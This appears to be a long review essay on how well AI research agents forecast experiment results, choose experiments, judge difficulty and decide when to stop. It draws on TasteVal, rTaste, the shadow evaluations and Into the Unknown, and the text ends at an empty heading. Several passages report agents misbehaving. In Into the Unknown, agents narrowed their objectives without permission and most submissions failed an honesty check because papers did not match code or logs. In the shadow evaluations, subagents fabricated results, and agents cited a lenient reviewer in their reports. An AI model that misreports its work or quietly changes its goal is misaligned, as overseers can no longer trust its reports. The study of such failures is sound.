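Giving a model records of similar experiments can improve its forecasts more than using a better model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, totaling about 172,000 GPU-hours. They asked models to predict the gain from each new change, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, where 1 means the order matched perfectly and 0 means no relation. Giving Claude Opus 5 records from the same research setup raised its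 average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on training small language models from scratch, records from other setups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

In one setup, Wang and colleagues compared 13 forecasting models. Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst forecaster with records beat the best one without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased its correlation by only 0.04. Records also improved the choice of experiments. When the forecaster had to choose three of sixteen, it lost an average of 58% less gain from missing the best candidate if it had records from the same setup.

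Past results can mislead when the setup changes. Most earlier experiments with variants of a training method called Muon had shown gains, so a simple formula that averages the results of similar experiments predicted that another variant would help. But the new setup already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse. Without access to records of earlier experiments, Opus 5 predicted the size of the decline almost exactly.

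Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that bring no improvement. Logs of ten failed detectors could help an agent predict how an eleventh will perform, if they include each detector's setup as well as its score. They would probably help less if the eleventh did not read activations. The evidence for transfer between setups comes only from small language models trained in similar ways.

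### Choosing experiments on a budget

Forecasts are useful to an agent only if they lead to better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the ability to choose good experiments, which it calls experimental research taste, on eight machine-learning tasks such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. It divides the work between two agents so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher sees scores on a validation set and plans the next experiment, but its final grade comes from a separate test set. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-center GPU, or after 120 hours in total.

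Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same Coder and the same budget. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

A model's score is its compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their final result and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model took all 40 hours to reach a result that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The comparison uses the final result of whichever run ended lower, since the other run must have reached that level at some point.

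Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half of their computing time on average, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months. Models are mainly getting faster at reaching good results, and an agent that makes fast early progress may still stall at the same level as a slower one.

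The division of labor does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did all the work itself. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the literature, so the benchmark mostly measures skill at choosing, combining and adapting known methods.

Models may depend heavily on a reliable score to guide them. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation set and the scoring function and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts did not face this version, so it is unclear how much of their lead they would have lost. Both models almost always built a substitute test. Opus 5.0 often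 used public data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting test often predicted the real score poorly. An agent without a reliable score can think its project has stalled when its test is bad, or blame the test when the project has stalled.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately on 1,173 experiments from 120 runs. They gave a model the task, the proposed experiment and the earlier results, and had it predict the next score. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. Current models have an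 error about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211. Their forecasts are good enough to help choose which experiments to run, but not to replace running them.

To judge whether progress has stalled, a researcher must know how much results vary by chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs the old and new versions once each, a change that has no effect will look at least one point better 24% of the time. An agent that keeps such changes will record steady progress even though its method isn't improving.

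Fable 5.1 also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, and usually canceled only when the code had a bug. It tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans typically changed one thing per experiment. Combining runs makes it harder to drop an idea after its first bad result and harder to interpret a failure.

A variant of Opus 5.0 did often record numerical predictions in advance and list conditions for stopping an experiment when it was made to think more. Jaffe and Sherburn required it to keep working during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version but cost 53% more. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. Even a real gain would not show that the stopping conditions caused it, because the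 variant also searched the literature more widely.

TasteVal cannot show whether an agent recognizes a hopeless task. Human experts could make substantial progress on every task, and the Researcher kept working until the budget ran out, so it never had to decide whether the remaining hours were worth using.

### Ranking one's own proposals

In ordinary research, an agent also chooses which question to ask. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent NLP papers and asked them to propose five small follow-up experiments for each paper. Every model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of instances that drafted and criticized proposals. For each experiment, the agent specified a measurable outcome, such as a difference of at least five percentage points, and estimated the probability that it would occur. It then ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

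Other agents attempted all 415 proposed experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each. These included the experiments ranked last, which an agent would normally have dropped. All but three attempts produced a usable result. Three AI auditors then judged the experiments, and two further checks compared them with published work. By these standards, 194 were sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

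The specified outcomes occurred in 37% of cases, and the agents predicted them better than a constant forecast would have. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average rate from the other papers. By contrast, a constant forecast beat the agents in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues. This time, only four of the six models were overconfident. On average, their probabilities were too high, while those from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were too low.

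But designing the experiments did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts. Kanke gave a fresh instance of the same model only the paper and the written proposals, without the code or the agent's notes. It forecast almost as well, with a difference in Brier score of 0.006, too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging the forecasts of six such readers gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents' own. A company could therefore get a second opinion cheaply by showing an agent's proposals to several other models.

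The rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, taking the experiment that the agent wrote first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment had an advantage of three percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so a real advantage is possible, but Kanke found no evidence of one. In 47% of cases the top-ranked experiment was also the one written first, because agents tended to rank their proposals in the order they wrote them.

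Agents also tended to propose obvious experiments first. Kanke had models read each paper and list the follow-ups they would expect, and 61% of the first proposals appeared on those lists, compared with 35% of the fifth. First choices were more likely than last choices to produce the specified outcome (47% against 29%). An agent that follows such a ranking will run more successful experiments, but will not necessarily learn more from them.

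Success depended partly on the threshold the agent chose. Four agents proposed tests of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but three agents had required a difference of five points and recorded a success, while the fourth had required eight and recorded a failure. Among all sound experiments recorded as failures, reviewers found clear or mixed evidence about the hypothesis in half, mostly against it. Among those recorded as successes, the evidence was inconclusive in 20%. An agent that counts only successes and failures would misread many of these results.

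Kanke's study has no human baseline, and AI models made all the quality judgments. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. They might rank more carefully if only their first choice received funding.

### Does the human record predict difficulty for AI?

An agent new to a problem can most easily judge its difficulty by how long people have worked on it without success. In mathematics, this has recently been a poor guide to what AI can solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Projecting the earlier rate forward would have given less than one in six months.

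Counterexamples, which might have been easy for a computer to find once someone looked, are a minority of the new results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples (21%) in a separate set of 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6.

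Experts were surprised by which problems were solved. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. One of OpenAI's results is a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says this had seemed "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined anyone would prove it without also proving the full hypothesis. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

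People may fail at a problem for reasons that do not apply to AI. In the same collection of reactions, Roman Sauer recalls using a favorite trick from one branch of mathematics in work on the curvature of spaces. OpenAI's models used that trick, and papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. If a solution needs tools from two distant fields, decades of human failure may only mean that few people know both. A model trained on the literature of both is less limited by this gap in knowledge, though it may have other weaknesses.

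Some problems also stay open because hardly anyone tries them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hoped that modern methods would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core that shows the limits of current knowledge. In the twenty months to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", and mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. An agent should ask how many people have seriously attempted a problem, as well as how old it is. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems for testing AI, estimate this number and how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving the problem. Comparing both estimates with AI results would show whether difficulty for humans still predicts difficulty for AI.

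OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems, so the recent successes do not mean that most open problems are now easy. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45% on different problems, so success depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Readers can't learn this from lists of successes alone. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI spent under $2,000 each to solve ten problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade, but did not say how many other problems OpenAI had spent that much on without success.

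The human record might still predict which problems are harder for AI, even if it no longer predicts how long they will stay unsolved, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. That is at least 18% of those the model attempted, compared with about 9% overall. But importance is different from difficulty, and famous problems have more literature for a model to use. Lists that mathematicians drew up before the recent results avoid the worst selection bias. METR's *Q* (2026), a note by an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses several such lists, including the Millennium problems, to measure the acceleration in mathematics, but describes the measure as crude.

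An agent facing an old problem should therefore use the success rate of similar agents on similar problems, if it can find one, and give the problem's age less weight. The figure of 32 in 100 counts problems that anyone resolved, after any number of attempts, so it is not the chance that one agent will succeed on its first attempt. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a proof. Agents may not make the same progress in a field that needs slow laboratory experiments, so the human record could remain a better guide there.

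### From experiments to problems and fields

An agent can correctly estimate each experiment's chance of success and still not know whether a problem is tractable. Suppose it has twenty experiments in mind, each with a 5% chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty depend on the same doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 5%. If exactly one is bound to work but the agent can't tell which, the chance is 100%. The agent's forecasts are the same in all three cases, so it also needs to know how the experiments depend on each other. Agents weren't asked to estimate this in any of these studies.

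Even a good estimate for the whole list would cover only the experiments the agent has thought of. A problem may be tractable by a method not on the list, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. The agent should report its estimate for the list separately from its estimate for the problem.

Kanke's review of related work describes several studies that have models predict which whole research directions researchers will pursue or which will attract attention. But popularity doesn't show that a field is tractable, since researchers can crowd into a field that then makes little progress. A direct test would collect models' probabilities of success before work begins, include problems that stay unsolved, and check the forecasts years later.

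OpenAI's 4,000 problems could have provided such a test in mathematics if the model had first stated its chance of solving each one. Each problem has a recorded success or failure after a similar amount of effort, so researchers could have measured how well the model judges difficulty across dozens of fields. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot work out what the model expected of the problems it failed to solve.

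## What do agents do when a long project stalls?

Most of the tests described so far ended within hours or, like TasteVal, kept the agent working until its budget ran out. An agent with several days and no set method also has to notice that a project has stalled and decide whether to repair it, start again or stop. Researchers have followed agents through only a few such projects. The most detailed record comes from the shadow evaluations Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026.

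### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so an agent could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona, the stable patterns in how it behaves, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether traits combine independently, and at least one test of whether the traits affect behavior the agent had not trained for.

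The other question was about the drift detector mentioned earlier. A tabular prior-fitted network (PFN) classifies the rows of a table by processing them together with labeled examples, without being trained on that table. If new rows differ from the examples, its accuracy can fall with no outward sign. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, without access to the correct labels for the new rows. The agent could read the network's activations and gradients, and its method had to depend on something specific to PFNs.

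Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 in API credits, a separate budget for GPUs, and 120 hours, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended by 24 hours. The agents could check their spending and the time at any point, and could start subagents with a clean memory. They could also request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. Because agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too quickly, the new instructions barred each agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

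### The personas run

The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tested the first, got some basic positive results, ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The subagent that was supposed to guard against this approved the exploration at the first request.

The agent had planned to show that training a trait also changes behavior outside the training, but dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. It then used much more compute to repeat the negative result on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. Its own reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One of them compared its method, which changes the model's weights, with a rival that steers the model's activations, giving both the same training budget. The agent's method turned out to be no better,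 which overturned the paper's main claim.

The agent reported that it had finished, although it rated its own paper below a weak accept. When it received the extra day, it spent nine hours on a new method, using three GPUs, and the method failed decisively. It recorded the failure and stopped after using $1,130 of its $3,000 budget.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the original paper, gave the result a 2 (reject). Africa's review suggests that the agent never fairly tested the claim it dropped. The agent had trained on small sets of texts that it wrote by hand or generated with the model. Africa thought this largely explained why the harmful behaviors it tested for never appeared, since they are hard to produce even under good conditions. A null result from such a weak test should barely lower an agent's estimate, as the power calculation earlier showed, but this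 one set the agent's direction for the next five days.

### The drift-detector run

The second agent, described earlier, rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Its exploration subagent twice refused to approve the agent's work but gave in on the second day. By then the agent had committed to a negative result, about 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, and it never changed its approach again.

The agent's engineering was good throughout. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing system directory. When repeating the experiment on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It finished with three and a half hours left, received the extension, and submitted a final draft two hours before the new deadline. It had spent $1,235 of its $3,000 budget.

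Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper a 1 (strong reject) and was certain of the verdict. But in Nguyen's own experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. So the agent was probably right about those approaches, even though its tests were weak. Its mistake was to treat the failure of those approaches as proof about the whole problem.

Six failed tests were not enough to support the claim that no signal inside the network can work. Suppose the agent began with a 60% chance that some signal could work and, if so, a 20% chance that any signal it tried would be a good one. If its tests were perfect, six independent failures would lower the 60% to 28%. If the tests missed half of all working signals, the estimate would fall only to 44%. The six tests also relied mainly on artificial changes to the data, so they were not independent, and the estimate should have fallen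 even less.

The paper reported one positive result, a simpler alarm that used only the network's predictions. It beat two published detectors on artificial shifts, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC dropped to 0.60 on real shifts. Nguyen noted that the alarm closely resembled existing methods.

### Quick to drop ideas, slow to drop the project

In each run, the agent abandoned some work too early and persisted with other work too long. The drift agent spent an average of two hours and twenty minutes on each of its six approaches, then about 128 hours on a paper that argued from their failure. In the 110 hours left before the original deadline, it could have tried about 47 more approaches at its early pace, or spent another 18 hours on each of the six. Telling the agent to persist longer might have helped with the approaches, but could have made it even slower to abandon the paper.

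The order in which the agents tested hypotheses added to the problem. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so a series of quick rejections left them with the weakest. Africa wrote in a progress report that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The two agents backtracked on a small scale by rerunning experiments, adding checks and making minor changes to their methods. Neither started over, although both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both constantly used subagents for other work and could have given a fresh one the original question.

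In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used language models to label what an agent was doing at each stage of a run on the drift question. They attribute the run to the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7. It generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated. Most of the activity was operational work and preparing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained period of generating hypotheses. The labels are model judgments, and several team members also worked on the shadow evaluations, so the analysis is not an independent test. But it fits the hour-by-hour account, in which running experiments and writing crowded out the search for a better idea.

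### Reviews that never changed the plan

The agents had a running measure of their progress, because they could send each draft to their own reviewer.

| Reviewer | Personas paper | Drift-detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reviewer | 3/10, then 4/10 three times | 4/10 ten times |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool | Accept, twice | Accept, twice |
| An author of the original paper | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

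Ten identical scores in a row are a stall by the agent's own measure. In the personas run, the number of weaknesses the reviewer listed rose from 10 in the first draft to 20 in the last. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents answered fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. In its final self-review, the drift agent raised Nguyen's main objection almost exactly, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", but it gave this similar weight to the many smaller objections it listed.

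The agents also gave too much weight to the one lenient reviewer, the Stanford tool. It recommended accepting early drafts, while the other outside tools and the agents' own reviewers were much more critical. Both agents cited the favorable verdict in their final reports.

It is unclear how much the agents should have learned from the rejections. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the agents' reviewer recognizes quality or rejects everything. If it rejects everything, ten rejections are no more informative than one. An agent could test this by requesting a review of a paper that the conference accepted in an earlier year. The reviewer was also too generous in calling the drift paper a "weak reject", since Nguyen saw no case for accepting it. A harsher verdict might have made a restart look more worthwhile.

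The agents did not make good use of their time and money either. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from records of human work, even though they can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a benchmark on improving small language models, and the testers had to prompt it to continue each time.

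Dishonesty was not the problem in these two runs. The agents gave up their more appealing initial claims in favor of negative results. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The time and API budgets were the same. If the agent stopped early, the software restarted it with a new review of its paper.

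GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It tried different hypotheses for most of those two days and began to scale one up only after most of the money was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing. It produced another negative finding from experiments too small to support it, although this agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift.

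Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures. The agents ran weak experiments for different reasons. Opus 4.8 committed early and left more than half its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol explored for longer and then could not afford a proper test. Both misjudged how much evidence their remaining budget could buy.

### Disagreement about the causes

The study's collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgment, faulty logic, or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent cannot let go of an early conclusion. Africa and Nguyen both found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents struggled later, when those hypotheses failed and they needed new ones.

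If agents stall because of lock-in, a fresh agent that knows the question but none of the failed attempts should be able to take a new direction, whereas if they stall because they lack creativity, the fresh agent should take much the same direction as before. The agents so rarely used subagents to restart that it isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

Expectations may also have shaped the explanation. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Seven of the twelve predicted that shortcomings in creativity and judgment would cause any failure. The main authors settled on the same explanation, and they acknowledge in the paper that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But nine of eleven respondents also expected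 an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, and neither agent did.

### What two projects can show

Two questions are a very small sample, and both are about machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and released what logs they can, so outsiders can judge part of this. The agents had six days, while the original authors had months and far more computing power. No human researcher attempted the questions under the agents' limits, so no one knows how many people would have backtracked in time.

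The most important limitation for judging difficulty is that the agents had to produce a paper. They could not report that they had failed or that the question needed more time, which may have pushed the drift agent toward a negative result. The original authors had also answered both questions, so the test, like FIRE-Bench, could not show whether an agent recognizes a goal it cannot reach.

Other researchers blame the scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who think the system had too few guardrails and that stricter software would fix some of the failures. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the drift agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each restart lost some context. The two runs failed in similar ways despite this difference, which suggests that the bug was not the main cause.

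The models are also no longer the newest. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with more papers and newer models. They also want to include "adversarial collaborators" who disagree with them about where AI research is heading.

### Into the Unknown

A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers some of those newer models. It tested nine agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 15 open problems in areas such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One problem is to find how much hardware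 noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Another is to replace a rule of thumb in a model of atomic forces with a function that has a physical basis.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, the research direction and the full list of conditions. Agents had no time limit. Whenever an agent ended its session, the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace, up to five times, until it judged its submission complete. GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times for honesty, completeness and scientific success.

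None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Only one was complete, and 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper did not match the code or the reported numbers did not match the logs. This differs clearly from the shadow evaluations, though the honesty check covers careless errors as well as deliberate ones. The newest models did better on this check. Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers and Opus 5.5 on four, while Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, passed on none.

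The headline figure of zero also reflects strict scoring, because a submission failed if it missed a single item. Astra satisfied 84% of the items about the research itself. An agent with an independent 84% chance of satisfying each of 30 such items would pass all of them only about once in 200 attempts. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items on scientific success, Astra passed on four of its 15 papers. The same model did the grading, which may have given Astra an advantage.

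To find out why the agents fell short, the researchers read the records of 64 runs. They found "insufficient backtracking" in 34 of them, meaning that the agent saw it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a poorer solution instead of trying to fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, then acknowledged that it also missed its data-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials in a further test. It then wrote the paper around these results.

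This resembles the caveats in the shadow evaluations, where the agents also described a fundamental problem accurately but did not fix it. Here, though, it is less clear that stopping was a mistake. Nobody had carried out these follow-ups before, so some of the conditions may be impossible to meet, and an agent that discovers this should report it. Lee and colleagues count stopping as a failure because the instructions set a fixed objective, but that does not show that more work would have achieved it.

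In 21 of the 64 runs, agents changed the objective without permission. They ran fewer experiments, chose an easier comparison or narrowed the goal. Such a change can hide a stall because the agent then makes progress against a lower standard.

The most common failing, in 58 runs, was lenient checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the script instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this report in later reviews, so it did not know that it had a problem to recover from.

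Longer runs did not tend to score better. Lee and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, here the chance that the longer of two runs scored higher minus the chance that it scored lower. When they compared different agents on the same problem, it was about −0.3 for the items on the research direction. That mostly reflects which agents are slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest, took a median of 19.5 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest, took 2.9. For runs by the same agent on different problems, Somers' D was close to zero. Neither comparison shows how an extra day would affect a particular project, because agents may take longer on problems that are harder for them.

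### Occasional successes

Agents showed similar weaknesses in two other studies, but also had a success in each. In ResearchGym, a benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, agents develop new methods for the problems in five recent machine-learning papers. They can use the data, existing baselines and test code, but do not see the original paper's method. The agents were impatient, managed their time badly and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. Yet in one run, an agent beat the solution from a 2025 spotlight paper at ICML, another leading conference.

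*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the research group Lossfunk to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents, each handling one stage. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth led to a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. One recurring problem was "implementation drift", in which the agents departed from the plan when it became difficult to carry out. This resembles the unauthorized scope changes in *Into the Unknown*.

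As with lists of solved problems, looking only at the successes would make these agents seem better than they are. Still, one success among several failures may be enough if there is a quick and reliable way to identify it. ResearchGym has a program that scores the results, but the shadow evaluations relied solely on experts who needed days to review a paper.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

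Mathematics has an even more reliable check, because a program can verify a formal proof. Suppose a company puts 10,000 agents to work on the same open problem for four days.

That is less time than either of the main shadow evaluations took, but the agents would work 960,000 hours in total, more than a century for one agent. With that many attempts, the group can still find a proof even if most of the agents have poor judgment. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and they work independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If nine out of ten give up too early to have any chance, the probability that someone succeeds is still 63%.

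The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the agents are independent. Copies of one model are likely to have similar habits, and both Opus 4.8 agents abandoned their best ideas within ten hours. If all 10,000 agents drop the only workable approach for the same bad reason, the group does no better than a single agent. Some agents need to stay with approaches that most of the others have rejected, much as Musgrave recommended for human researchers.

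Parallel search also depends on recognizing a success. A proof checker accepts a correct formal proof and rejects a flawed one, so the group needs only one good attempt and can discard the rest. But a reviewer of research papers makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 agents write papers, ten of which are good, and a reviewer accepts those ten along with 5% of the others. The reviewer will accept about 510 papers, and only one in 51 will be good. The Stanford tool, which recommended acceptance for drafts of both rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, would not help find the good ones.

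Even a perfect proof checker can't determine when an agent should stop. It can find a gap in a particular proof, but an agent would expect many flawed proofs whether the theorem is false or only hard to prove. Searching for a disproof at the same time helps, because the checker can confirm that too. If neither search succeeds, the agent still has to estimate its chances from its failures.

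## Why do agents quit too early or too late, and what helps?

The same agent can drop ideas too quickly and hold on to a failing project for too long, as the drift-detector agent did. Both problems also occur in mathematics agents. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that language models abandon strategies partway through hard proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar system that often kept patching one flaw in a proof without getting closer to a full solution. However, stopping sooner could have lost some of the solutions it did find, because it seems to have reached them only after several rounds of criticism and revision.

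No general instruction to persist more, or less, can cure both faults, so the right remedy depends on what causes each.

### Attachment to an earlier decision

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated a classic experiment on this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division did over five years, and then split another $20 million between the two.

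A person who escalates gives more money to a division they chose after it fails than after it succeeds. The model o4-mini did the opposite, giving its chosen division an average of $4.65 million after a failure and $14.41 million after a success. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, to a failing division that a predecessor had chosen. When it instead advised a vice president, it supported plans to reinvest in a failing division in 0 of 500 trials. It also supported only 12.6% of plans to move money out of one, so it may have been rejecting most plans after bad news.

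Escalation did appear when two copies of the model discussed the decision. When the copies decided as equals, 99.2% of pairs escalated, compared with 46.2% when one copy was in charge and the other advised. These figures may be unreliable because the paper's statistics are inconsistent. The paper lists about 68 escalating pairs as the expected number in each group if rank made no difference, but its totals imply about 182.

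In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice president who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options in it, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But it may only have been acting out the character, who also had financial reasons to favor the division.

Past investment alone did not make o4-mini escalate its commitment, so it is a weak explanation for why research agents persist. The results suggest that instructions to advocate for an approach, and groups of equal agents that have to agree, are more of a concern. However, these results come from one older model making one or two decisions about money, rather than doing days of research.

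*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five language models in a fishing game. A player picks crab, octopus or fish and tries to fill a net with it, turn by turn. Switching to another animal empties the net, but the amounts on offer change, so switching is often still the better choice. The persistence score is how much better switching must be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player scores 0, and a player who switches too soon scores below 0.

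| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched goals too rarely to be scored. It switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched too soon.

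Some of this may reflect poor play rather than attachment to a goal. Qwen persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives. In the study's main game, players chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover the recipes. Claude chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts worked. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose to 45%, but it repeated its goal 96% of the time. Claude did not switch more when it played better, though a player who has found a working recipe has less reason to switch.

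Newer models may still have this problem. GPT-5.4, which played on a web page as the human players had, tended to repeat the same goals and ingredients whether or not they worked.

### Reluctance to expect no effect

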